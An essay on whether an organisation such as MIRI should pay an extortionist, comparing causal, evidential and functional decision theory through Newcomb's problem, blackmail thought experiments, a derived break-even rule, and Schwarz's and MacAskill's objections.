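# Should an AI research organisation pay an extortionist? Functional decision theory, reputation and the evidence

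## Extortion, blackmail and three decision theories

Extortion means demanding money or another concession under threat of harm. The target can usually cut the immediate loss by paying, but a reputation for paying may attract more extortionists. The problem interests philosophers of rational choice because theories that agree about everyday decisions can disagree about whether to pay. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed the theory of that name (FDT), whose followers, they say, resist extortion. People often cite FDT for the view that one should refuse to pay.

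Both authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach meant to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Nate Soares was its president in October 2026, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

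In June 2021 a commenter on an internet forum argued that if MIRI had paid an extortionist, as its critics allege, it had failed to act on its own beliefs, because it had earlier published a paper implying that paying is a mistake. Supporters who valued MIRI for taking ideas seriously, the commenter said, therefore had reason to trust it less. The commenter granted that this complaint means little to anyone who rejects FDT or sees no great harm in paying. Another participant saw nothing obviously terrible in reaching a legal settlement with a person who had made such a demand. They disagreed partly about what kind of payment was at issue, and the ordinary terms for such payments are imprecise.

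### Threats, trades and warnings

Strictly speaking, blackmail is extortion by a threat to reveal information. Writers on decision theory often use the word for extortion of any kind, and some of their blackmail problems involve no secret. The loose use is old. *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (Hardin, 1993) traces the word to the tribute that English people living along the Scottish border gave to Scottish chieftains in return for freedom from raids. The same payment could be a fee for a service, if the chieftains kept other raiders away, or extortion, if it bought protection from the chieftains' own raids.

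The difference is the situation the farmer would otherwise have been in, which philosophers call the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* compares two proposals of the same logical form. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. A salesman tells a customer that he will provide a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she doesn't. In each case, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. The passer-by would normally keep her valuables and come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. The customer would normally get no free holiday, so the salesman is making an offer.

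As a rough test, a proposal is a threat rather than an ordinary trade if the recipient would have been better off had the other party never approached. One therefore wants traders to expect a yes and extortionists to expect a no.

The test has to start from the time before the extortionist approaches the target, because afterwards extortion and trade look alike. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs of extortion match those of bargaining over gains from trade, since some payment would leave both parties better off than if the extortionist carried out the threat. A target who considers only the options now available will think paying is worthwhile.

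The test has trouble with lawsuits, because a defendant would also be better off had the plaintiff never appeared, and it would be odd to call every plaintiff an extortionist. The problem is that the baseline can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts the best-known example, from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose between the two baselines by asking which course of events the recipient prefers.

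The moral baseline seems the better one for a lawsuit. If the defendant owes damages, the right comparison is with a world in which the defendant has already paid them, so the plaintiff's demand takes nothing the defendant is entitled to keep. A settlement is then a compromise over a disputed debt. A plaintiff who knows the suit is groundless and files it only to be paid to drop it comes much closer to extortion.

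In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguished threats from warnings. He defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something in a given situation that one would plainly prefer not to do if the situation arose. He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have reason to do it anyway. A householder is warning a trespasser if she says she will call the police, but threatening him if she says she will shoot him.

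The difference between a threat and a warning matters to anyone considering a rule of ignoring threats. Carrying out a threat brings in no money and leaves the extortionist worse off, so there is little point in threatening a target who will never pay. A warning describes what will happen even if the target stands firm. A borrower who treats the bank's repossession letter as extortion and refuses to pay loses the house. A plaintiff who would rather go to trial than drop the claim is also giving a warning, and the defendant's refusal to settle will not end the case.

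Blackmail in the strict sense doesn't fit neatly here, because the threatened act is often lawful and may do the blackmailer little harm. Reporting a crime to the police is lawful, and asking someone for money usually is too, yet combining them can be a crime. Kiener describes one explanation, that the wrong lies in linking the two. Someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial has tied a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. The legal scholar James Lindgren, whose view Hardin discusses, held that the blackmailer bargains with someone else's chip, such as a deceived spouse's, whereas a prosecutor who offers a plea bargain uses the public's chip for the public's good. Hardin finds this attractive but incomplete, because Lindgren gives no moral theory to explain why it should matter who owns the chip. Hardin himself thinks that convention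 separates a lawful plea bargain from an unlawful one, which might count as blackmail.

A demand that combines a legal claim with an offer of silence may be a settlement proposal, blackmail or a mix of both. An outsider cannot tell which it was just from knowing that money was paid.

### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

To compare risky options, decision theorists use expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

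EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × V(*o*).

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all want to maximise this number. They disagree, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, about how an agent should imagine the world in which she does *a*.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or box B alone. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

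Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what the predictor did earlier, so a follower of CDT treats the contents of box B as fixed when she compares her options. Let *p* be the chance that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor will typically have predicted this and left box B empty, so she gets $1,000.

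Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had done. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she could be 99% confident of finding the million, so that act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box and usually gets the million. The objection to EDT is that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that also defends FDT, faults EDT for giving weight to spurious correlations and CDT for dismissing some correlations that should count.

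Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicted the choice by working out where the agent's reasoning would lead. So when an agent who follows FDT imagines her reasoning ending in "take one box", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. Her method is closer to CDT, though, because she asks what would be different if her procedure gave another answer. In the formal version, she varies the output of a function, whereas the CDT agent varies a physical act.

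Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between such a decision and the predictor's forecast subjunctive dependence. It holds between a decision and anything that would differ if the decision procedure gave another output. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, because both compute the same sum. An occasional error weakens the link without destroying it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else had the answer been different.

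It is less clear how to tell, in a real situation, which facts depend on one's decision in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For example, an extortionist who has studied a target closely may resemble the second calculator, but one who sends the same message to a thousand addresses has predicted nothing about any particular recipient.

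Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could do this, for example by rewarding only those who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she responds to the choice and not to how the agent arrives at it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money. A committed causal theorist will probably be unmoved, since the boxes are already in front of her and taking both gets her an extra $1,000.

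A CDT agent would, however, sign a binding contract to take only box B if she were offered one before the predictor had decided, because signing then causes the predictor to fill the box. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a later act that one might otherwise not choose. Schelling's example, borrowed from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, is a dieter who accepts a wager so that breaking the diet will cost money. An organisation worried about extortion could similarly promise its donors a refund larger than any likely ransom if it ever pays one.

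A follower of FDT needs no contract, because she already acts the way she would have wanted to commit herself to act. For the same reason, it often makes more sense to ask which policy she should have than which act she should choose. A policy is a rule that covers every possible situation, such as "refuse all threats". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies rather than acts, but they say both versions give the same answers to the problems in their paper.

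### One demand for $50,000

In an invented case, an extortionist has obtained an organisation's private correspondence and wants $50,000 to keep quiet. Disclosure would cost the organisation $1,000,000, and if it refuses to pay, there is a 50% chance that the extortionist will carry out the threat. A probability below 100% is realistic on Schelling's definition, since the extortionist would rather not act. Paying costs $50,000, while refusing costs 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 on average, so paying is cheaper by $450,000.

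The result assumes that the money buys silence, which an extortionist cannot guarantee, but only severe doubts about this would justify refusal by themselves. Suppose that an extortionist who has been paid still publishes with probability *q*. Paying then costs $50,000 + *q* × $1,000,000, which is less than $500,000 as long as *q* is below 45%. The payment is therefore worth making if it lowers the chance of disclosure by more than five percentage points.

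Changing decision theory does not help so far either. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever everything that varies with the agent's act does so because the act causes it. Suppose that the extortionist sent the demand without predicting the reply, and that nobody else will ever hear how the organisation responded. The choice then affects only what this extortionist does next, so an FDT agent pays, just as the other two do. FDT therefore does not support refusing in every case.

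The case for refusing must therefore rest on something outside the single encounter, such as the extortionist's predictions. Suppose the extortionist chooses targets by predicting who will pay. Whether the demand arrives then depends on how the target would respond to it, much as the contents of box B depend on what the agent will take. An organisation that would pay receives the demand and loses $50,000, while one that would refuse, and whose refusal the extortionist foresees, receives no demand and loses nothing. An FDT agent treats that saving as a reason to refuse even after the demand arrives. A CDT agent does not, because refusing can no longer prevent the demand, though she would gladly have committed to refusing beforehand.

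Reputation, by contrast, affects later extortionists, who learn what the target did and choose their victims accordingly, even if the present one foresaw nothing. This is ordinary cause and effect, so a CDT agent can give it full weight. In the invented case, refusing costs $450,000 more than paying, so it saves money only if it prevents more than nine later payments of $50,000. Whether it would depends on how extortionists behave. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats such signalling effects separately from the one-shot case and cautions that they can point in both directions.

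The forum complaint against MIRI appeals to FDT, so it rests mainly on the extortionist's ability to predict whether the target will pay. A donor who had never heard of FDT could still object that a payment might attract other extortionists. Secrecy weakens only this second argument, which is about reputation. A secret payment does no damage to reputation, but the extortionist may have made the demand only because the payment was foreseeable. A public refusal may deter later extortionists even if the present one picked the target at random. If the extortionist picked at random and the payment will stay secret, neither argument gives the organisation a reason to refuse.

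## How functional decision theory decides whether to pay

Most extortionists presumably choose their targets with some foresight, but not perfect foresight, so anyone who wants FDT's advice needs to know how much is enough for it to recommend refusing to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares do not state a general rule, but their worked examples contain a numerical answer.

### The AI trader and the virus

The argument for refusing predates the name FDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagined an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and so can predict exactly what it will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the system will stop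 it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code and so releases the virus. If the system were one that refuses to pay, the researcher would not have released the virus and the system would have lost nothing. Whether the threat arrives therefore depends on how the system would respond to it. Soares and Fallenstein call this case counterfactual blackmail.

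CDT recommends different actions before and after the virus appears. A programmer who follows CDT and expects such a researcher will build a system that refuses to pay, but a system that itself follows CDT will pay once the virus appears. Soares and Fallenstein propose choosing the best policy before taking account of what one has observed, and then following it. An agent that does this concludes that the best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, so it refuses when it sees one. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the philosopher David Gauthier and Wei Dai, who proposed an "updateless" decision theory in 2009.

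A variant called retro blackmail shows that choosing policies is not quite enough. The researcher copies the system's original code, and the system then gets a chance to rewrite itself. After that, the researcher decides about the virus, using the old code to work out whether the system will have rewritten itself to refuse. A system that follows CDT thinks it can't influence what the researcher finds in the old code, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself, only the risk of being stuck with a refusal that costs $150 million when paying would have cost $100 million. In one version of the problem, it would spend $49 million to avoid the change.

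Soares and Fallenstein think the system has overlooked that it and the researcher's copy run the same reasoning. They will therefore reach the same conclusion, so the system should choose as if it were deciding for both. An organisation is in a somewhat similar position when an extortionist has already read years of its internal emails. Its decision today can't change those emails, but they may still be a good guide to what it would decide.

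### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares combine these ideas in one decision rule:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in *A* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is what the agent has observed, such as a blackmail letter.
- *A* is the set of acts open to her, here paying and refusing, and *a* is one of them.
- *P* stands for her beliefs, expressed as probabilities. They cover ordinary events and also the outputs of mathematical functions, including her own decision procedure.
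- *G* is a graph, meaning a diagram of arrows that shows what else would change if a given thing changed. The arrows stand for subjunctive dependence, so one of them can run from her decision procedure to an extortionist's prediction of it.
- *V* is the value of the outcome, and E(*V* | …) is its expected value under the condition written after the bar.
- "do" is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone.
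- "argmax" picks out the act with the highest expected value.

The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears twice in the formula, with two meanings. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. Inside the brackets, it is a variable in her model of the world that stands for her procedure's output, and she tries different values for it. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inner letters to distinguish the two. The formula is circular, but harmlessly so, because she can refer to the output before she knows what it is.

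The matching rules for the two rival theories are

CDT: argmax over *a* in *A* of E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*),

EDT: argmax over *a* in *A* of E(*V* | Act = *a*, Observation = *x*).

CDT and EDT agents both take the observation as settled and compare acts only within worlds where the letter has come. An FDT agent uses the letter only to decide which variable to set, which is her procedure's output on receiving a letter rather than its output on receiving none. She still considers worlds in which no letter came. For extortion, this difference matters at least as much as the better-known one between setting a physical act and setting the output of a function.

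The formula takes *G* as given. In an extortion case, most of the disagreement will be about the arrow from the target's decision procedure to the extortionist's choice of target, and how reliable that arrow is.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a case similar to the virus case but with lower stakes. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and he has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, he cannot call it off, so the agent cannot hope that he is bluffing. Only a payment of $1,000 from her within 24 hours will stop it. She learns all this from a letter. The blackmailer can predict perfectly whether she will pay on receiving the letter. He wants the $1,000 but not the publicity, so he starts the program if and only if he predicts that she will pay.

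Suppose the letter has arrived. A CDT agent treats the running program as a fixed fact. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays.

An EDT agent pays too. She already knows from the letter that the program is running, so her act gives her no further evidence about that, and given that it is running, paying is better news than refusing. In the standard Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because she cannot see into box B and her act is good evidence about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if box B is transparent and she can see the million inside, she takes both boxes, for the same reason that she pays here.

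Because the blackmailer can follow this reasoning, he starts the program against CDT and EDT agents alike, and each loses $1,000.

An FDT agent with the same letter in her hand compares two settings of her own procedure:

1. She sets its output, on receiving a letter, to "pay". The blackmailer's prediction changes to match, so he starts the program, the letter comes and she pays. She loses $1,000.
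2. She sets the output to "refuse". The prediction again changes to match, so he never starts the program and no letter comes. She loses nothing.

She therefore refuses. She knows the letter has come, but she still gives weight to a world without it because she thinks that if her decision procedure gave a different answer, she might have observed something different. Critics such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagree that she should refuse.

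Functional decision theory's advice to refuse can hurt the victim only if the blackmailer can wrongly predict her response. A blackmailer who always predicts correctly never sends a letter to someone who would refuse.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares next suppose that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Someone who would pay still gets a letter every time and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Refusing costs $100 less on average, so the FDT agent refuses.

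Among 10,000 such refusers, nine would get a letter and lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 payers would lose $10 million. The refusers lose less as a group, but only because 9,991 of them never hear from the blackmailer. A refuser who gets a letter knows that she is one of the nine and that paying $1,000 would save her $1,000,000. Under FDT, she should still refuse, because if her decision procedure paid in this position, everyone who used it would have received a letter.

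The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that rate she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which she pays, but they print the error rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011%, refusing would cost only $110 on average and she should refuse, whereas at 0.11% it would cost $1,100 and she should pay.

In the paper that people cite for refusing blackmail, the FDT agent pays if the blackmailer misjudges more than one in a thousand refusers. This break-even error rate is the demand divided by the damage, or $1,000 / $1,000,000. In the virus case, if the damage is exactly $150 million, the rate is $100 million / $150 million, or two thirds. The AI trader should then refuse as long as the researcher would mistakenly release the virus against fewer than two thirds of refusers. An FDT agent therefore has the least reason to refuse when the demand is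 small relative to the damage.

### The general rule

The same comparison works for any demand. Let

- *r* be the chance that the target receives a threat if its policy is to refuse,
- *p* be the chance that it receives one if its policy is to pay,
- *c* be the chance that the extortionist carries out the threat after a refusal,
- *D* be the damage if he does, and
- *M* be the money he demands.

A policy of refusing costs *r* × *c* × *D* on average, and a policy of paying costs *p* × *M*. FDT therefore recommends refusal when

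*r* × *c* × *D* < *p* × *M*,

or, after rearranging,

*r* / *p* < *M* / (*c* × *D*).

The left-hand side is the share of threats that would still be made if the target's policy were to refuse. The right-hand side is the loss from paying divided by the loss from refusing, once a threat has been made. A CDT agent facing a single secret demand considers only the right-hand side and pays if it is below one. In Mechanical Blackmail, *p* and *c* are both 1, so the error rate alone determined the decision.

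The rule assumes that the target faces at most one threat, that payment ends the matter, and that dollars measure how much an outcome matters. Yudkowsky and Soares make the last assumption explicitly. For an organisation that could not survive losing $1,000,000, *D* should be larger than that figure.

In the invented case of the stolen correspondence, the extortionist demands $50,000, disclosure would cost $1,000,000, and he carries out the threat half the time. If an organisation known to pay has a 20% chance of receiving such a demand, paying costs 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 on average. Refusing costs *r* × $500,000 on average, where *r* is the chance that an organisation known to refuse receives the demand.

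| Chance of a threat if the organisation would refuse | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 | Either |
| 4% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Pay |
| 20% | $100,000 | $10,000 | Pay |

In the last row, threats arrive equally often whatever the policy, so refusing deters nobody and costs ten times as much as paying. In the 4% row, refusing prevents four fifths of all threats, but an FDT agent should still pay, because in this example refusal has to prevent more than nine tenths of them to be the better policy. The proportion matters, so if a payer's chance of a threat were 2% instead of 20%, a refuser's would have to be below 0.2%.

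One can also read the condition as a claim about who sends threats. Suppose some extortionists study their targets and never threaten one that would refuse, while others threaten everyone. Refusal is the better policy only if the first group sends more than 90% of the threats that a payer would receive. Evidence that an organisation paid therefore does not show that it went against FDT unless one also has some idea of these proportions.

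The result also depends on the other numbers. If the extortionist carries out only one threat in ten, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 10%, so refusal only has to halve the number of threats to break even. The case for refusal is also stronger if he might break his word. If he publishes anyway after 10% of payments, a policy of paying costs 0.2 × ($50,000 + $100,000) = $30,000, and the break-even chance is 6%. If he keeps his word and asks for only $5,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.2%. Paying a small demand is therefore easier to justify, provided that a policy of paying small demands does not bring many more of them.

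An FDT agent can also respond differently to different demands, because her procedure takes the observation *x* as an input. A message plainly sent to thousands of addresses is a different observation from one that quotes the minutes of the last board meeting, so she could pay the first sender and refuse the second.

An extortionist who knew this would disguise the tailored demand as a mass mailing. Some defenders of FDT compare the problem to a driver facing a boulder. They say she should swerve if the boulder happens to roll down a hillside, but not if someone has turned himself into a boulder because he expects drivers to swerve, since he is then making a threat. The distinction is sound in principle, because his behaviour still depends on what he expects drivers to do, but it is of limited use to a driver who cannot tell the two cases apart. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist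 confusions about game / decision theory*, argued in 2023 that choosing policies in advance does not remove each side's incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's. If enough extortionists succeed in this, *r* approaches *p* and the case for refusing disappears.

### A demand that CDT agents also refuse

An agent can refuse to pay without following FDT. In a problem called XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means "exclusive or"), an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. He explains all this in the letter.

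An EDT agent who receives the letter pays because, if she pays, the house must be free of termites, which would be excellent news. But paying can't get rid of termites, which is why a CDT agent refuses. An FDT agent refuses because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If an agent with termites were asked what would have happened had she paid, a CDT agent would answer that the letter would still have come and she would have wasted $1,000, while an FDT agent would answer that the letter would not have come.

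The problem adapts an earlier one from Soares and Fallenstein, in which an AI trader assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. A trader that follows EDT pays whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Its average loss is about $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a trader that refuses.

Strictly speaking, this is not extortion, because the predictor makes no threat. The nearest practical equivalent is a request for money to suppress documents that a newspaper already has. An organisation doesn't need a theory of prediction to refuse that request, because the payment would not buy anything.

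### What an organisation must believe

An organisation that follows FDT and has received a real threat should refuse to pay only if it holds certain beliefs, most of them about the extortionist.

The organisation must believe that the extortionist chose his target based on how he expected it to respond. Extortionists may choose targets by other things, such as an organisation's bank balance or whether it has insurance. Two organisations with the same balance and insurance would then receive the same letter even if only one of them would pay. DiGiovanni thinks most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem fail in roughly this way, because given certain other information, the agent's decision no longer bears on the prediction. Without such a link, FDT and CDT agree, and MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says the two theories usually behave similarly.

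The organisation must also believe that the extortionist has something to lose by threatening a refuser. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay that defends a modified form of FDT, illustrates this with ransomware, where the extortionist encrypts a company's data and charges for its recovery. In the essay's example, a refusal leaves him with a wasted hack, bad publicity and trouble with the police, so he predicts the company's answer before he attacks. The essay adds these costs to an existing thought experiment to give him a reason to leave refusers alone. The cases from MIRI are more extreme, since the extortionist stands to lose as much as the victim. Someone who can send threats for nothing and publish stolen files without risk has much less reason to care who will pay.

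Whether the organisation should refuse also depends on how confident it is that its decision process is linked to whether it receives a demand. The essay's modified agent starts from CDT's recommendation. She then looks for links between her decision process and the rest of the world, using ordinary evidence such as a predictor's track record, and weights each by the probability that it is real. She departs from CDT only if the weighted result is better. In the $50,000 case, suppose a refuser never receives a demand if the link is real, and loses $500,000 on average if it is not. She should refuse only if she is more than 90% sure of the link. At 70%, the expected cost of refusing would be 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000, three times the demand.

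A human extortionist probably could not often justify that much confidence. The essay argues that when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a shrewd person relying on gut feeling, one should usually take both boxes, because the connection between choice and prediction is real but limited. By the same reasoning, one should often pay an extortionist who is acting on a hunch, at least when the demand is small compared with the damage. How well extortionists actually predict their victims has to be judged from the records of kidnapping and ransomware.

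The extortionist must also be able to tell that the organisation would refuse. If he expects it to pay and it refuses, it receives as many threats as an organisation that pays and still suffers the losses that come from refusing, as in the last row of the table. This may happen if the board privately decides to refuse but its emails suggest that it would give in. Conversely, a board that announces a policy of refusal but would abandon it under pressure benefits only while extortionists believe the announcement. An extortionist who can predict the board's real behaviour will ignore the announcement.

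FDT could favour refusal even against an extortionist who writes to everybody, because he stays in business only if enough of his targets pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten voters who each gain $1,000,000 if all ten vote, though voting costs each of them $1,000. An FDT agent votes if she knows that the others reason as she does, because she expects them to reach the same conclusion. Similarly, organisations that all decided about extortion by the same reasoning could treat their refusals as a single choice, and together they might make mass extortion unprofitable. But each organisation would have to believe that many other targets decide as it does. If most of them take the advice of their insurers and lawyers instead, it can infer little about their decisions from its own.

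## Objections to refusing once the threat has arrived

An FDT agent who refuses to pay after receiving an extortionist's letter does so because people who would refuse receive fewer letters. Critics reply that this can no longer help her, since she has already received one. Schwarz makes the objection most bluntly in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal's editors rejected the paper.

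### Ruin or one dollar

In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim, and she can prevent this by paying him $1 once. He predicts people's responses extremely well but not infallibly, so he may occasionally blackmail even a committed refuser. She is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again, so refusing would not discourage later blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". The blackmailer might well have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses, but he has already threatened her, so that is no longer an option.

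He admits that this isn't much of an argument. He finds refusing absurd, while Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

The example also needs a more accurate predictor than it seems to, because FDT's break-even error rate is very low when the demand is tiny. If ruin means losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he misjudges one in a thousand, which most people would still call extremely reliable, the FDT agent also pays the dollar. A human blackmailer is unlikely to be as accurate as the example requires. The example can still count against FDT, because a theory of rational choice ought to give sensible advice even in unlikely cases.

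Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. Over a lifetime, an agent known to follow FDT may do better, because blackmailers seldom threaten her. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about its lifetime results. But even by that measure FDT may not do better, since someone might deliberately disadvantage agents who follow it.

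When a reader pressed him in January 2019, he granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than selfish CDT agents. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He thought CDT generally does better by that measure, though he couldn't prove it was the right measure.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to lead worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent considers what would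 follow if FDT gave different advice to everyone who uses it, not only what follows from her own dispositions. By the same reasoning, an organisation that owed its existence to a predecessor's refusal to pay might have to refuse now, even if refusing did nothing for it.

### How likely one was to be here

Defenders of FDT reply that the victim's response helps determine how likely she was to be in this position at all. In May 2020 a reader sent Schwarz one version of the argument. The "you" being threatened in the description of the case might be the real victim, or the victim as the blackmailer imagines her while he decides whether to write. Someone who pays is almost certainly the real victim, but someone who refuses is probably imagined, because real refusers hardly ever receive a threat. Refusing therefore probably has no bad consequences.

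Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see the argument's point, but he denied that the events leading up to a situation generally affect which choice is right. FDT implies that they do, and he found no argument for this in the reply.

The argument that the victim may be imaginary might persuade an AI system if a predictor could copy and run it, but it is unlikely to persuade a board of directors, since no extortionist can run a copy of the board that experiences opening his letter. But an FDT agent can accept that she is real and that the letter has come, and still judge her response by the odds that held before it came. Schwarz judges it by what she can still change. They agree on the arithmetic, so more of it will not settle their disagreement.

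### A causal theorist with pride

Schwarz accepts that agents who refuse blackmail have an advantage, and that situations with this structure have probably come up often in human evolution. But he thinks no new decision theory is needed to explain the advantage. Suppose the victim has a strong sense of pride and would rather see herself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit. She then prefers to refuse, and will do so if she follows CDT. Blackmailers who know this will leave her alone, just as they leave an FDT agent alone. If Schwarz were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

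An organisation has no pride of its own, so the preference would have to belong to its directors. In the invented case of the stolen correspondence, paying costs $50,000 and refusing costs $500,000 on average. Let *S* be the sum that the directors would give up to avoid submitting to an extortionist. They refuse if

*S* > *c* × *D* − *M*,

where *c*, *D* and *M* are again the chance that he carries out the threat, the damage and the demand. Here *S* has to be more than $450,000.

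Directors like these would not behave quite as FDT recommends. Their pride does not depend on what the extortionist foresaw, so they would also refuse someone who had written to a thousand organisations at random, even though refusing him deters nobody. An FDT agent would pay him if the payment stayed secret. But the directors would pay too if the threat were large enough. If disclosure would cost $10,000,000, refusing would cost $5,000,000 on average, and directors with an *S* of $1,000,000 would pay the $50,000, so an extortionist who knew this would look for a more damaging secret.

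Refusing out of pride can also harm other people. If the stolen files contain employees' medical records, the employees suffer for the directors' refusal, and donors may not want their money spent on the directors' pride. But the preference for refusing may come from moral conviction rather than vanity. Many people think it wrong to give money to criminals, whatever the consequences for themselves, and a board that shares this view can refuse on those grounds without any theory of prediction.

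### The bomb and the note

The philosopher William MacAskill made the objection to refusing more general in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He uses a case called Bomb to show that FDT violates this principle.

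An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in the left-hand box only if the answer was "right". The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note explaining that she had predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what she did.

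CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live, while an FDT agent takes the bomb. If her procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in that box, which saves her $100. The note corresponds to the blackmail letter in the earlier examples, and the $100 to the ransom. If she values her life at *D* dollars, a policy of taking the left-hand box costs her 10⁻²⁴ × *D* on average, so it is better than paying as long as *D* is below $10²⁶.

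MacAskill finds this much harder to believe than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He expects some readers to object that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world, and he replies that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

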